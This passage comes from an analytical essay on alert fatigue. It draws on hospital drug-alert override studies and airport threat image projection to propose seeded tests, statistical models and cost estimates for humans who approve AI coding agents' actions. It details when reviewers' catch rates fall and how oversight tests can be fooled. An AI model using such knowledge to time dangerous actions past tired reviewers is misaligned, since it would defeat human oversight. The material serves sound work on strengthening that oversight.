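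Alerts about the most dangerous drug combinations were no more effective. AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (2020) summarises a study by Edrees and colleagues of about 16,000 high-priority alerts at an academic health centre. Prescribers overrode 96% of them, and 45.4% of the overrides that the researchers reviewed were appropriate. For the most severe interactions, prescribers overrode 87% of alerts, and only one in 193 overrides (0.5%) was appropriate. Experts had earlier marked these combinations for blocking outright, so almost any override would be inappropriate under criteria based on the same view.

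The 45.4% figure understates how often overrides were appropriate. Edrees and colleagues reviewed all 193 of the most severe overrides but only 371 of the other 15,125, and 68.7% of those 371 were appropriate. The most severe overrides therefore made up a third of the sample but only about 1% of the total. Weighting each group by its true size gives about 68% appropriate. That is close to Slight and colleagues' figure, although the two samples are too different for the match to mean much.

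Edrees and colleagues also looked for harm in the 423 reviewed cases where the patient actually received the drug. They found 29 adverse drug events, or injuries from a medicine. Villa Zapata and colleagues note that these followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones, which works out at about 20 and 9 events. The reviewers therefore found no injury after about nine in ten inappropriate overrides. Almost a third of the injuries followed decisions that the reviewers thought correct, so the outcome is a poor guide to whether a decision was sound.

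Overrides seemed much more justified at another hospital, which also classed the alerts as very severe. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts, and pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Nearly half the alerts concerned one pair of blood thinners. The system checked for interactions over too long a period, so it may often have warned about a drug that the patient was just stopping. Pharmacists may not have considered every prescription they left unchanged ideal, but the prescribers seem unlikely to have been wrong nearly every time.

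These figures don't measure the share of real dangers that clinicians caught, which also depends on how many of the accepted alerts were right. At Nanji and colleagues' hospital, clinicians overrode 68 of every 100 interaction alerts, 26 of them wrongly, and accepted the other 32. If all 32 pointed to real dangers, the clinicians caught 32 of 58 real dangers, or 55%. If only half did, they caught 16 of 42, or 38%. Finding the actual share would require judging a sample of the accepted alerts as well.

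### Two explanations for overriding

Some prescribers may override alerts because they are worn out by the number of them, or because most are irrelevant or repeat something they have already considered. Either would produce a high override rate, and a hospital with many alerts usually has many irrelevant ones, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Removing half the alerts at random would help show whether doctors override alerts because too many are irrelevant or because there are too many in total. Suppose a doctor sees 100 alerts, of which 20 point to real dangers, and accepts 12 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. The override rate is 80%. After the removal, the doctor sees about 50 alerts, 10 of them real, so the proportion of real alerts is the same. If irrelevance is the cause, the doctor should accept about 6 of the 10 and 4 of the other 40, which keeps the override rate at 80%.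 If quantity is the cause, the doctor should become more attentive and accept perhaps 8 of the 10.

Repeated alerts complicate the test. If an alert would have appeared twice for the same patient, random removal often leaves only one, so fewer of the remaining alerts are repeats. The experiment would therefore need to remove all of a patient's alerts about a given problem, or none. Removing alerts this way is a method for finding the cause, but it would not be a sensible policy, because in this example the doctor would get no warning about ten real dangers.

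Removing only irrelevant alerts can't show which of the two explanations is right. If the hospital removed 50 of the 80 irrelevant alerts and the doctor treated the remaining alerts as before, the override rate would still fall from 80% to 70%. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. Retiring half of all alerts would cause the same drop if the pharmacists had been overriding every retired alert, even if they paid no more attention to the rest.

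### Comparing prescribers who see more and fewer alerts

Prescribers override most alerts even when they see few, which suggests that quantity is not the main cause. In *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014) studied 461 physicians in a large teaching hospital system over four days. They saw an average of 1.3 alerts a day and overrode 93%. The number of alerts a physician saw explained only 3% of the variation in override rates (R² = 0.03, p = 0.41), and Bryant and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue does not seem to contribute to overrides.

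The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. With 461 physicians, an R² of 0.03 would have been highly significant, so a p-value of 0.41 implies that the test used only about two dozen data points. Perhaps the researchers grouped physicians by their number of alerts. Four days is also too short to show whether months of alerts had already fatigued all the physicians, and when nearly all of them override almost every alert, there is little variation to explain. The low volume of alerts is stronger evidence than the correlation, because reading one or two a day shouldn't exhaust anybody.

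Alerts were even less frequent in the practices that Slight and colleagues studied. Over three years, 1,718 prescribers received 24,849 interaction alerts, or about five each per year. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports 197,288 medication alerts of all kinds over three years, also for 1,718 prescribers, or about 38 each per year. Some prescribers saw far more than the average, but it is still hard to blame a 60% override rate on fatigue when prescribers averaged less than one alert a week.

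In the same research on kidney alerts, prescribers who triggered more than 20 alerts in three years overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% among those who triggered 20 or fewer. But 20 alerts in three years is a light load. Prescribers who trigger many kidney alerts may instead treat many patients with poor kidney function and be used to prescribing for them, although reviewers judged only 29.4% of a sample of overrides appropriate.

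### Workload, repetition and time

Ancker and colleagues tried to separate the causes using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and screening tests. The researchers compared the clinicians' acceptance rates with how much work they did, how many reminders they received per visit, and how many of those reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

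| Change | Effect on acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|
| 100 more visits a year | No significant effect (rate ratio 1.01) |
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower (0.70) |
| Repeats up by 5 percentage points | 10% lower (0.90) |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher (1.91) |

Busy clinicians were no more likely to ignore reminders, which counts against general tiredness from work as the explanation. Repeats had a larger effect than the 10% figure makes it seem, because clinicians differed widely in the share of repeats they received. The middle half ranged from 16.5% to 35.1%, a difference that would lower acceptance by about a third. Acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%, so it had almost no room to fall and is weak evidence for or against either explanation.

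Limited time, rather than fatigue, could explain most of the effect of extra reminders. A doctor with time to act on only one reminder per visit accepts a third of them when three appear and a quarter when four appear, a relative fall of 25%. Fatigue also doesn't explain why clinicians with more drug alerts accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured factor, such as how many medicines the patients took.

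Ignoring reminders may also cause the repeats, because a reminder about an overdue vaccine can return at the next visit if nobody acts on it. Clinicians who ignore reminders would then receive more repeats and more reminders per visit, and the data would look the same as if the repeats had caused the neglect. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeated reminders that they had overridden the first time, and 51.9% of those they had first accepted. This could be because they had already made a decision about the patient or because some clinicians override everything.

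Ancker and colleagues tested desensitisation separately by following six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians became desensitised, acceptance would start high and then decline. This happened with only one of the six, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and these clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been used to reminders in general before the new ones were introduced.

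### Following one alert for months

The best evidence that the number of alerts matters comes from a single alert whose content stayed the same while the number of other alerts grew. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses*, followed an alert that told physicians when a patient's questionnaire suggested depression. It appeared at 55,649 visits to 418 physicians over 41 months. Recording a diagnosis, opening further guidance or confirming that treatment was under way each counted as a response. The alert did not interrupt physicians, so they could ignore it.

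Physicians responded to a steady 50% to 60% of these alerts in the early period. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts at the same visits doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Responses then declined gradually over many months. The decline began before a major upgrade to the record system in November 2019 and before California's Covid shutdown in March 2020, so neither can have started it.

Murad and colleagues found that the number of non-medication alerts a physician had seen in the previous 90 days predicted the physician's responses better than the number of alerts at the same visit.

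| Alerts seen in previous 90 days | Odds of responding, compared with the lowest group |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 125 | 1 |
| 125–333 | 1.12 |
| 334–720 | 0.71 |
| More than 720 | 0.38 |

If physicians in the lowest group responded to 38% of alerts, an odds ratio of 0.38 would lower that to about 19%. Response rates did not fall as alerts rose to 333, so the decline seems to begin at around four alerts a day. The highest group saw more than eight a day. A developer who answers dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day is well above that, if the comparison applies at all.

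Murad and colleagues got similar results when they compared each physician only with their own record at other times, so the pattern isn't just due to some physicians being both busier and less responsive. But exposure increased over time, and the researchers did not adjust for the date, so anything else that gradually discouraged physicians after June 2019 would look like an effect of exposure. They also don't say whether the new alerts were useful. Physicians may have learned that most of the alerts on that screen weren't worth opening, in which case the alerts' irrelevance caused the drop in responses. A physician could also treat the depression without responding to the alert.

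Responses also declined in an experiment with one repeated alert, which asked physicians to consider patients for a clinical trial. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) covers 36 weeks of these alerts. Ancker and colleagues report that the response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over that period. Health Data Management's *Study* adds that referrals to the trial fell faster than responses. This looks like desensitisation, but physicians may also have run out of suitable patients they hadn't already considered. Recruiting for a trial is also easier to neglect than preventing a harmful prescription.

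Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) found in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* that the override rate for opioid allergy alerts rose between 2004 and 2013, to 89.7%. Of the recorded "allergies", 38.2% were side effects such as an upset stomach rather than immune reactions. Doctors who see such warnings for a decade could tire of them, but they could equally learn that the warnings are usually wrong.

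### Quantity or relevance

The irrelevance of alerts explains high override rates better than their number does. Prescribers overrode 60% and 93% of alerts in settings where the average prescriber saw very few, and reviewers often found that most overrides were justified. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential earlier review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that prescribers overrode.

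More alerts probably make matters worse, at least when there are already many. Besides Murad and colleagues' results, Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which health workers received public health messages at different rates. Each extra message per week lowered the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. The trial tested memory rather than whether people act on warnings, but randomisation rules out systematic prior differences between those who got more messages and those who got fewer. In another small study they cite, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides of blood-thinner alerts was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time.

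Repeated irrelevant alerts can also turn overriding into a habit, as in the cry-wolf effect, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Edrees and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Prescribers accepted 12.7% of the most severe alerts and 4.2% of the rest, but if they had weighed each alert, they should have accepted far more of the most severe ones. Treating the most severe alerts as dangerous and the rest as harmless gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about 1.4. Those values are close to the rough estimates for Anthropic's testers, but the true d′ is probably higher because some of the other alerts were dangerous too.

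People can have this habit without feeling fatigued. Some hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they never relied on them. One said, "so there's no fatigue involved there". Asking these staff in a survey whether they felt tired of alerts would not reveal the problem.

The right fix depends on whether reviewers miss dangers because they see too many alerts or because almost all the alerts are harmless. If a coding agent asks permission to list files 50 times a day, giving half the prompts to a colleague would help only if the number of prompts is the problem. Each reviewer would still see almost nothing but harmless requests and could form the same habit of approving them automatically.

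### Judging approvals before calling them failures

Checking a sample of the approvals, as the hospital researchers did, would help show whether a 97% approval rate is a problem. Two people could independently judge each approval against written criteria, using only what the reviewer could have seen or looked up at the time. They shouldn't know whether the action caused damage, because a reckless approval usually does no harm and a reasonable one occasionally does.

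A simple random sample of approvals would be inefficient. If 5 actions in 1,000 are dangerous and the reviewer stops 3, the roughly 970 approvals contain 2 misses, so the judges would read nearly 500 approvals for each miss they found. An employer could instead follow Edrees and colleagues' design and examine every approval of the riskiest kinds of action, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company, along with a small sample of the rest. The employer would then need to weight the results by how common each kind of action is, or the reviewer would look worse than they are. The judges should also examine some refusals, because a catch rate can't be calculated from approvals alone.

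Repeated approval requests should be counted separately. A developer who approves the same test command for the twentieth time may be sensibly relying on an earlier decision, like a doctor renewing a drug combination that the patient already tolerates. The earlier decision no longer applies if the agent has since changed the script that the command runs.

Some approvals depend on a later check. For example, a developer may let an agent edit a file and plan to read the changes afterwards. This can be sound if the edit is easy to undo. The judges would need to find out whether the developer ever read the changes, since the doctors studied by Slight and colleagues did the monitoring they had promised only about a third of the time.

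## How to measure whether reviewers' accuracy falls with volume

Auditing past approvals finds few misses because dangerous actions are rare. A seeded test measures the catch rate much faster. Testers take known dangerous actions, make them harmless, and mix them in with real requests, then record whether the reviewer catches each one. Placing these seeds both early and late in sessions shows how the catch rate changes with the number of requests a reviewer has already handled.

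Anthropic's test of 1,053 people was a seeded test, with one seed per person. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, recommends tracking over time the share of seeded faults a reviewer catches, as an indicator of vigilance. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) demands more broadly that organisations explicitly test reviewers' power to judge and intervene, instead of just claiming to have a human in the loop.

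### Why records of ordinary work aren't enough

Employers may hope to use the approval rates and response times they already have instead of seeds. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often the machine is wrong, since someone who never overrules a fallible machine isn't reviewing. This check exposes only the worst reviewers. Someone who refuses a random 3% of requests would pass it but catch only 3% of dangerous actions.

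Reading time is more informative, but it can fall without a detectable loss of accuracy. The English mammography experts read a quarter faster by the end of a long session and showed no significant drop in cancers found. Other signs of effort are even harder to interpret. When Dissanayake and colleagues had people check a coding agent's work, those who fixed a silent defect had spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, so a keystroke log would have made the more successful reviewers look less engaged. Eye movements also differed between successes and failures across the whole group, but most of these differences disappeared when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures, and one reversed.

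Stated confidence is no substitute either. In the first round of that experiment, people rated their confidence at 4.30 out of 5 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Asking how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better. The 16 people who fixed one defect and missed another rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the one they fixed. But different people used the scale differently, so the ratings couldn't show which of two people had checked more carefully.

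### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used seeded tests for more than twenty years. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe one of the few vigilance studies of people at work, in which researchers mixed simulated data into the live traffic that 16 radar operators were watching and found no decline in vigilance.

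The airport version is called threat image projection. The X-ray system has a library of about 1,000 pictures of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items, and adds one to roughly 1% to 4% of the images of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projected one. If it was, they examine the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), the system also alerts screeners when they have missed a projected threat.

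The largest evaluation, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), analysed 1,199,838 projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. With about 100 projected threats per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and 30% from chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 projected threats per screener, depending on the half-year.

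They then compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of these items, a lower rate than for projected threats. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item, enough to raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores therefore reflect the ability to find real items, but they are only a rough guide to any one screener's ability. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

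Researchers have also used projected threats to study how time on task and workload affect detection. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) reports a checkpoint study in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) gives more detail on the 22 screeners who set their own pace. Over four months, they examined about 250,000 images containing more than 6,000 projected threats, and their detection declined only when bags came quickly. Differences between screeners accounted for 9.9% of the variation in detection, whereas time on task, pace, date and time of day together accounted for 1.8%. Because screeners differ this much, comparing some people early in the task with other people late in it can easily make a difference between people look like fatigue.

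Projected threats sometimes look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a sample of images, and 24% had visible faults, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers gave 600 of the images to 83 other screeners. Threats lying at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but this raised the airport's overall detection rate by only about 1 percentage point. Simple, uncluttered bags had a much larger effect. Without those images, the detection rate was about 10 points lower. Presumably, a terrorist would choose a cluttered bag and an attacker would hide a harmful command in a long script, so a test made up of short, blatant commands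 will overstate reviewers' accuracy.

Projected threats also appeared in about 2.9% of bags at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, whereas real bombs are extremely rare. People find a larger share of targets when targets are common, so the scores probably overstate how well screeners would do without the system. This matters less at airports, which keep the system running partly to make threats less rare. But an employer who seeds approval requests for a month and then stops can't assume that the measured catch rate will last.

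### Writing and placing the test items

The employer should define a dangerous action in writing before anyone writes a test item. As with past approvals, two people then judge each proposed item independently, and the main test includes only the items they agree on. Otherwise the "misses" will include sensible decisions, such as letting Yan's simulated assistant phone the airport.

Each dangerous item needs a harmless twin that looks much like it. If one request would delete a folder of customers' uploads, its twin might delete a folder of temporary files with a similar name. When reviewers refuse a twin, it counts as a false rejection. Ordinary requests are less useful for measuring false rejections because fresh reviewers refuse so few of them, and Skinner and Giesbrecht warn that a stricter criterion can't be distinguished from weaker discrimination when there are very few false alarms.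 Refusals of ordinary requests are also ambiguous. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false alarm rate from the bags that screeners rejected, because many contained oversized bottles of liquid or broke some other rule. Developers also refuse safe commands when they would rather do the job another way.

The items should vary in difficulty, because an item that everybody catches or everybody misses provides no evidence about fatigue. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace their easiest images once the average detection rate approaches 90%. For approval gates, the greater risk may be a detection rate that is too low, since reviewers who catch only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session have little room to get worse.

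Approving a test item must do no damage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an audit becomes an incident if a failed test can alter a live system. Anthropic avoided this by changing only the text of the prompt. The gate should discard the test item whatever the reviewer decides, then show the real request it replaced, much as screeners re-examine a bag without the projected threat. The gate should also hide the decision on the test item from the agent, which might otherwise change its plans because the reviewer refused something it never proposed.

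A computer should choose the seeded items and their positions at random before the session begins, because a supervisor who chose the moment might wait until a reviewer looked tired. Each reviewer should get several seeded items, some early and some late, and each item should be equally likely to appear in either position. The system then records the reviewer's decision, the response time, the kind of request, the number of earlier requests in the session and the time since the last break.

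The analysis also needs a definition of a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked their results using cutoffs from 10 minutes to eight hours without a decision. A gap between approval requests may only mean that the agent is busy and the developer is working on something else, so the system should also record activity outside the approval gate.

### Estimating the accuracy curve

A simple model for the chance p that a reviewer catches a seed is

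log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bn + ct + k,

where a is the reviewer's own starting level, n is the number of earlier requests in the session, t is the number of minutes since a break, and k is an adjustment for the kind of request. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a catch. Using log-odds keeps p between 0 and 1 and lets the same decline apply to good and bad reviewers. If the catch rate fell from 17% to 5% over 50 requests, with nothing else changing, b would be about −0.027. Each further request would then multiply the odds of a catch by about 0.973. A better reviewer with the same b would go from 60% to 28% over those 50 requests.

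Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used a similar model, which grouped decisions by expert and experts by screening centre. They let the curve for recalls bend at the 20th and 40th woman, because recalls fell fastest at the start of a session. An employer should allow for bends too, since a straight line could hide a drop that ends within the first 30 requests.

Random placement lets the model distinguish a tired reviewer from one who was always fast and careless. Suppose one reviewer catches 5% of seeds throughout a session, while another catches 17% early and 5% late. Their late results are the same, but with enough seeds at both ends of the session, the careless reviewer will have a low a and a b of about zero, while the tired one will have a higher a and a negative b. Chance aside, the second reviewer's decline can't come from harder items or from a change in who was reviewing.

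Reviewers with short sessions never see a late seed, so the employer should compare early and late seeds only within sessions that reached the late positions. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did something similar by repeating their analysis for sessions of each length.

The number of requests and the time since a break normally rise together, so the employer has to randomize breaks to separate their effects. It could give a random half of the sessions a break after 40 requests and the other half a break after 80, then compare how many seeds reviewers catch around the 90th request. Both groups will have handled the same number of requests, but the second will have rested more recently. If the second group catches more, rest helps. If both catch equally few, the number of requests is the more likely cause.

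The refusal rate on the harmless twins shows what kind of decline has occurred. Suppose a fresh reviewer refuses 60% of dangerous items and 10% of their harmless twins, and later refuses only 40% of the dangerous items. If the reviewer now refuses about 5% of the twins, the log-odds of refusal have dropped equally for both, and the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting. If the reviewer still refuses 10% of the twins, they have become worse at telling the two apart. A reviewer who approves a third of requests without reading them, and judges the rest as before, would refuse about 7% of the twins, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the first two kinds of decline. Response times help identify unread approvals, which usually take only a second or so.

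Anyone who calculates d′ from these rates should check that the two bell curves have the same width, as d′ assumes. In a laboratory experiment with screeners, Buser estimated that the curve for harmless bags was about 0.65 times as wide as the curve for bags with threats. With those widths, raising the threshold by one standard deviation of the harmless curve adds 0.35 to the calculated d′, even though discrimination hasn't changed. That increase could hide a real loss of discrimination. Buser estimated the widths from screeners' results when threats were in an eighth of the images and when they were in half, then used a corrected measure, d<sub>a</sub>.

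### How many seeds it takes

Suppose an employer wants to know whether the catch rate really falls from 17% early in a session to 5% late. The usual formula for the number of seeds needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if reviewers' accuracy doesn't fall, the test would wrongly find a difference about one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With p₁ = 0.17 and p₂ = 0.05, the formula gives 103 seeds early and 103 late. At one seed per 200 requests, those 206 seeds require about 41,000 requests, and detecting a smaller decline would require many more.

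| Fall in catch rate | Seeds needed, early and late together | Requests at 1 seed in 200 | Requests at 1 seed in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% to 5% | 206 | 41,200 | 10,300 |
| 17% to 11% | 1,042 | 208,400 | 52,100 |
| 60% to 40% | 190 | 38,000 | 9,500 |
| 60% to 50% | 770 | 154,000 | 38,500 |

A developer who answers 100 requests a day would need 412 working days to answer 41,200, while 20 such developers would need about 21 days. At 8 seconds each, the seeds would add less than half an hour of review in total, since the developers would be answering the other requests anyway.

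These figures assume that half the seeds come early and half late. If only a quarter of requests come late in a session, the employer needs about 82,000 requests to get 103 late seeds, unless the system seeds late requests more often. Spreading seeds evenly shows how accuracy changes throughout the session, but detecting the same straight-line fall then takes about three times as many seeds as it would with half at the very start and half at the very end.

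Pooling reviewers' results shows whether the group's accuracy falls, but shows little about any one reviewer. If a reviewer catches 2 of 10 seeds, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 51%. Pooling also works much better when every reviewer gets both early and late seeds. If some reviewers instead got 10 early seeds each and others got 10 late ones, more seeds would be needed. With a tenth of the variation lying between reviewers, as in Buser's field study, the number of seeds would be multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 195 in each group.

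Small teams that do high-stakes reviews can't pool enough decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff manually review about 50 transcripts of AI agents' work a week, chosen from those that automated monitors have flagged. If one transcript in 200 were a seed, they would see one every four weeks and need about 16 years to see 206. A team like this needs to either seed far more densely or run separate test sessions, in which people know they are being tested.

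### How a seeded test can mislead

Denser seeding gives an answer sooner but may also change the accuracy it is meant to measure. If 1 real request in 200 is dangerous, adding one seed in 50 makes apparent danger about five times as common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make people more alert. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of displays. The researchers added 50 displays to the 250 real ones. In one version, all 50 had a target and were spread among the real displays. In the other, half had a target and all 50 were shown in a block halfway through. Both versions improved detection of the real targets without increasing false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets helped because people came to expect targets more often, and that the benefit was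 mostly limited to targets resembling the added ones.

That helps safety but distorts the measurement. The spread-out version raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, so one seed per 200 items should have a much smaller effect. The employer could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to one seed per 200 items or one per 50 and comparing their catch rates on the same items. A higher rate in the one-in-50 group would mean that seeding had made people more alert, and that the other group's result was closer to normal work. If most seeds involve deleting files, reviewers may also get better at spotting only deletions. The employer could check for this by occasionally seeding a new kind of danger.

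Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Buser and colleagues found that average detection of projected threats rose over four years, but they couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had come to know the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. Adding new items alongside old ones would help separate the two explanations, because greater skill should improve detection of both, whereas familiarity should improve detection only of the old ones. Apollo Research used a similar method to test Anthropic's automated check. After Anthropic had used one set of attacks to strengthen the check, Apollo tried a second set that the company had never seen. If reviewers instead recognise test items because they look artificial, they will refuse the matched harmless items almost as often as the dangerous ones.

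If reviewers disagree with the employer about what is dangerous, their measured accuracy will be too low throughout, but it won't necessarily fall with volume, because the disputed items are as likely to appear early as late. The employer can spot these items because even fresh, careful reviewers allow them, or because one team allows them and another refuses them. The employer should ask the reviewers why they allowed these items before counting the approvals as misses, and should report the results with and without the disputed items.

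Seeded tests can also damage trust, especially if scores affect people's jobs. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results on projected threats. A developer who fears being caught out may start refusing anything unusual, which would show up as a jump in refusals of ordinary requests soon after people learn about a test. Others may turn the prompts off, which would lower the share of sessions that use manual approval. Telling reviewers in advance that tests will occur, without saying when, is fairer and less likely to cause resentment. Disciplining someone over ten seeds would still be unfair, because ten seeds are too few to measure a reviewer's accuracy reliably.

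Immediate feedback can also mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projected threat. A developer who refuses a suspicious request and then learns that it wasn't a test might make the same mistake and approve it on the second attempt. The employer can check the log for such reversals, and can avoid prompting them by withholding all test results until the session ends.

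## How to price one more approval request

An employer who has measured the accuracy curve can put a dollar value on a session of reviews. If a reviewer handles n requests, the net benefit is

q·H·Σc(k) − n·w·t − (1 − q)·L·Σf(k),

where both sums run from the first request to the nth. (Here H means harm and c means the catch rate. The formulas for d′ used the same letters for other things.)

The first term is the harm the reviewer prevents, where q is the base rate of dangerous actions, H is the average harm if one goes ahead, and c(k) is the catch rate on the kth request. The second term is the cost of the reviewer's time, where w is the hourly wage and t is the time per request. The third term is the cost of false rejections, where f(k) is the false rejection rate on the kth request and L is the cost of each false rejection.

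The time t should include how long a developer takes to get back to the interrupted work. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, people who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. A developer who answers 100 prompts a day at 10 seconds each spends 17 minutes on them, or 3.5% of an eight-hour day, so reading time alone can't explain the gap. Recovering from the interruptions may take far longer than reading the prompts, but the gap may also exist because the most productive developers adopted auto mode first.

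H also needs adjusting, because after a reviewer catches an error, someone still has to do the job another way. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models when workers hand tasks to AI, adds the cost of redoing the work whenever a check finds an error. In the formula above, H is therefore the harm minus that cost.

### Fifty requests

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, a dangerous action does $10,000 of harm on average, and a reviewer who earns $90 an hour spends 10 seconds on each request. These values are invented. For the accuracy curve, suppose the catch rate starts at 17% and falls in a straight line to 5% after 50 requests. Those two rates come from Anthropic's paid testers, but different people saw the early and late commands, so the true decline may be smaller. The example ignores false rejections for now.

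Each request then carries $10 of expected harm (q·H) and takes 25 cents of the reviewer's time.

| 50 requests | Catch rate stays at 17% | Catch rate falls from 17% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without review | $500.00 | $500.00 |
| Harm averted by the reviewer | $85.00 | $55.60 |
| Cost of the reviewer's time | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| Net benefit | $72.50 | $43.10 |

The decline in accuracy costs $29.40, more than twice as much as the reviewer's time. Review is still worthwhile throughout the session, because reviewing even the 50th request averts 52 cents of harm for 25 cents of time. But review prevents much less harm than an employer would expect from the early catch rate, and most of the $500 in harm would occur even if accuracy didn't decline.

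When less is at stake, the falling catch rate can make reviewing every request lose money. If q·H is $2 instead of $10, a review is worth its 25 cents only while the catch rate is at least 12.5%, which holds through the 19th request. Reviewing all 50 would lose $1.38, but an employer who assumed a constant 17% catch rate would expect to gain $4.50.

### What an extra request does to the others

Now suppose that the gate also asks about a harmless action, such as listing the files in a folder, at the start of the session. The request that would have come first now comes second, so the reviewer catches it with probability c(2) instead of c(1). The second request becomes the third, and so on down to the last. The total loss on the n original requests is

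q·H·{[c(1) − c(2)] + [c(2) − c(3)] + … + [c(n) − c(n+1)]} = q·H·[c(1) − c(n+1)],

because all the terms in between cancel. This is the attention cost of the extra request. In the example it is $10 × (0.17 − 0.05) = $1.20. Adding the 25 cents of time brings the price of asking about the folder to $1.45, nearly six times what an estimate based on minutes would give.

An extra request affects attention only for the requests that come after it, so its attention cost depends on when it arrives. That cost is 60 cents halfway through the session and zero at the end.

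An extra request may also be worth reviewing for its own sake. If it is as risky as the others and comes first, the reviewer averts $1.70 of harm on it but $1.20 less on the rest, a net gain of 50 cents. Adding it at the end, where the catch rate is 5%, also gains 50 cents. When all requests are equally risky, their order makes no difference, and the attention cost is simply why a longer session brings diminishing returns.

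The attention cost matters much more when requests differ in risk. Reviewing a request at the start of the session costs $1.45 in time and lost attention, so it is worthwhile only if the request carries at least about $8.50 of expected harm. If the request carries $1 of expected harm, a 10-second check averts only 17 cents of that harm, so it isn't worth making even though it may look worthwhile.

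This calculation treats every request as equally tiring, which is doubtful. A familiar command to list files probably takes less effort to read than a long script. But a run of trivial requests may do extra damage by leading the reviewer to assume that requests are never dangerous.

It also assumes that accuracy falls with the number of requests. If accuracy falls with time on watch instead, an extra 10-second request only delays the ones after it by 10 seconds. With requests two minutes apart and the same overall decline, the attention cost would be about 10 cents.

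### Recent models of the cost of review

Few recent models of human review include an attention cost, because most treat the reviewer's accuracy as fixed. The most detailed model comes from Scale AI, in *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 16 AI systems audit the same 750 cases from medical records and report their confidence in each answer. An employer could accept the confident answers and send the rest to a clinician. The researchers looked for the cheapest confidence cutoff that would make the combined system reliable enough.

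In the simplest version of their model, each case costs a fixed amount to run and each review adds another fixed amount. The share of cases that the combined system gets right is

(share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate).

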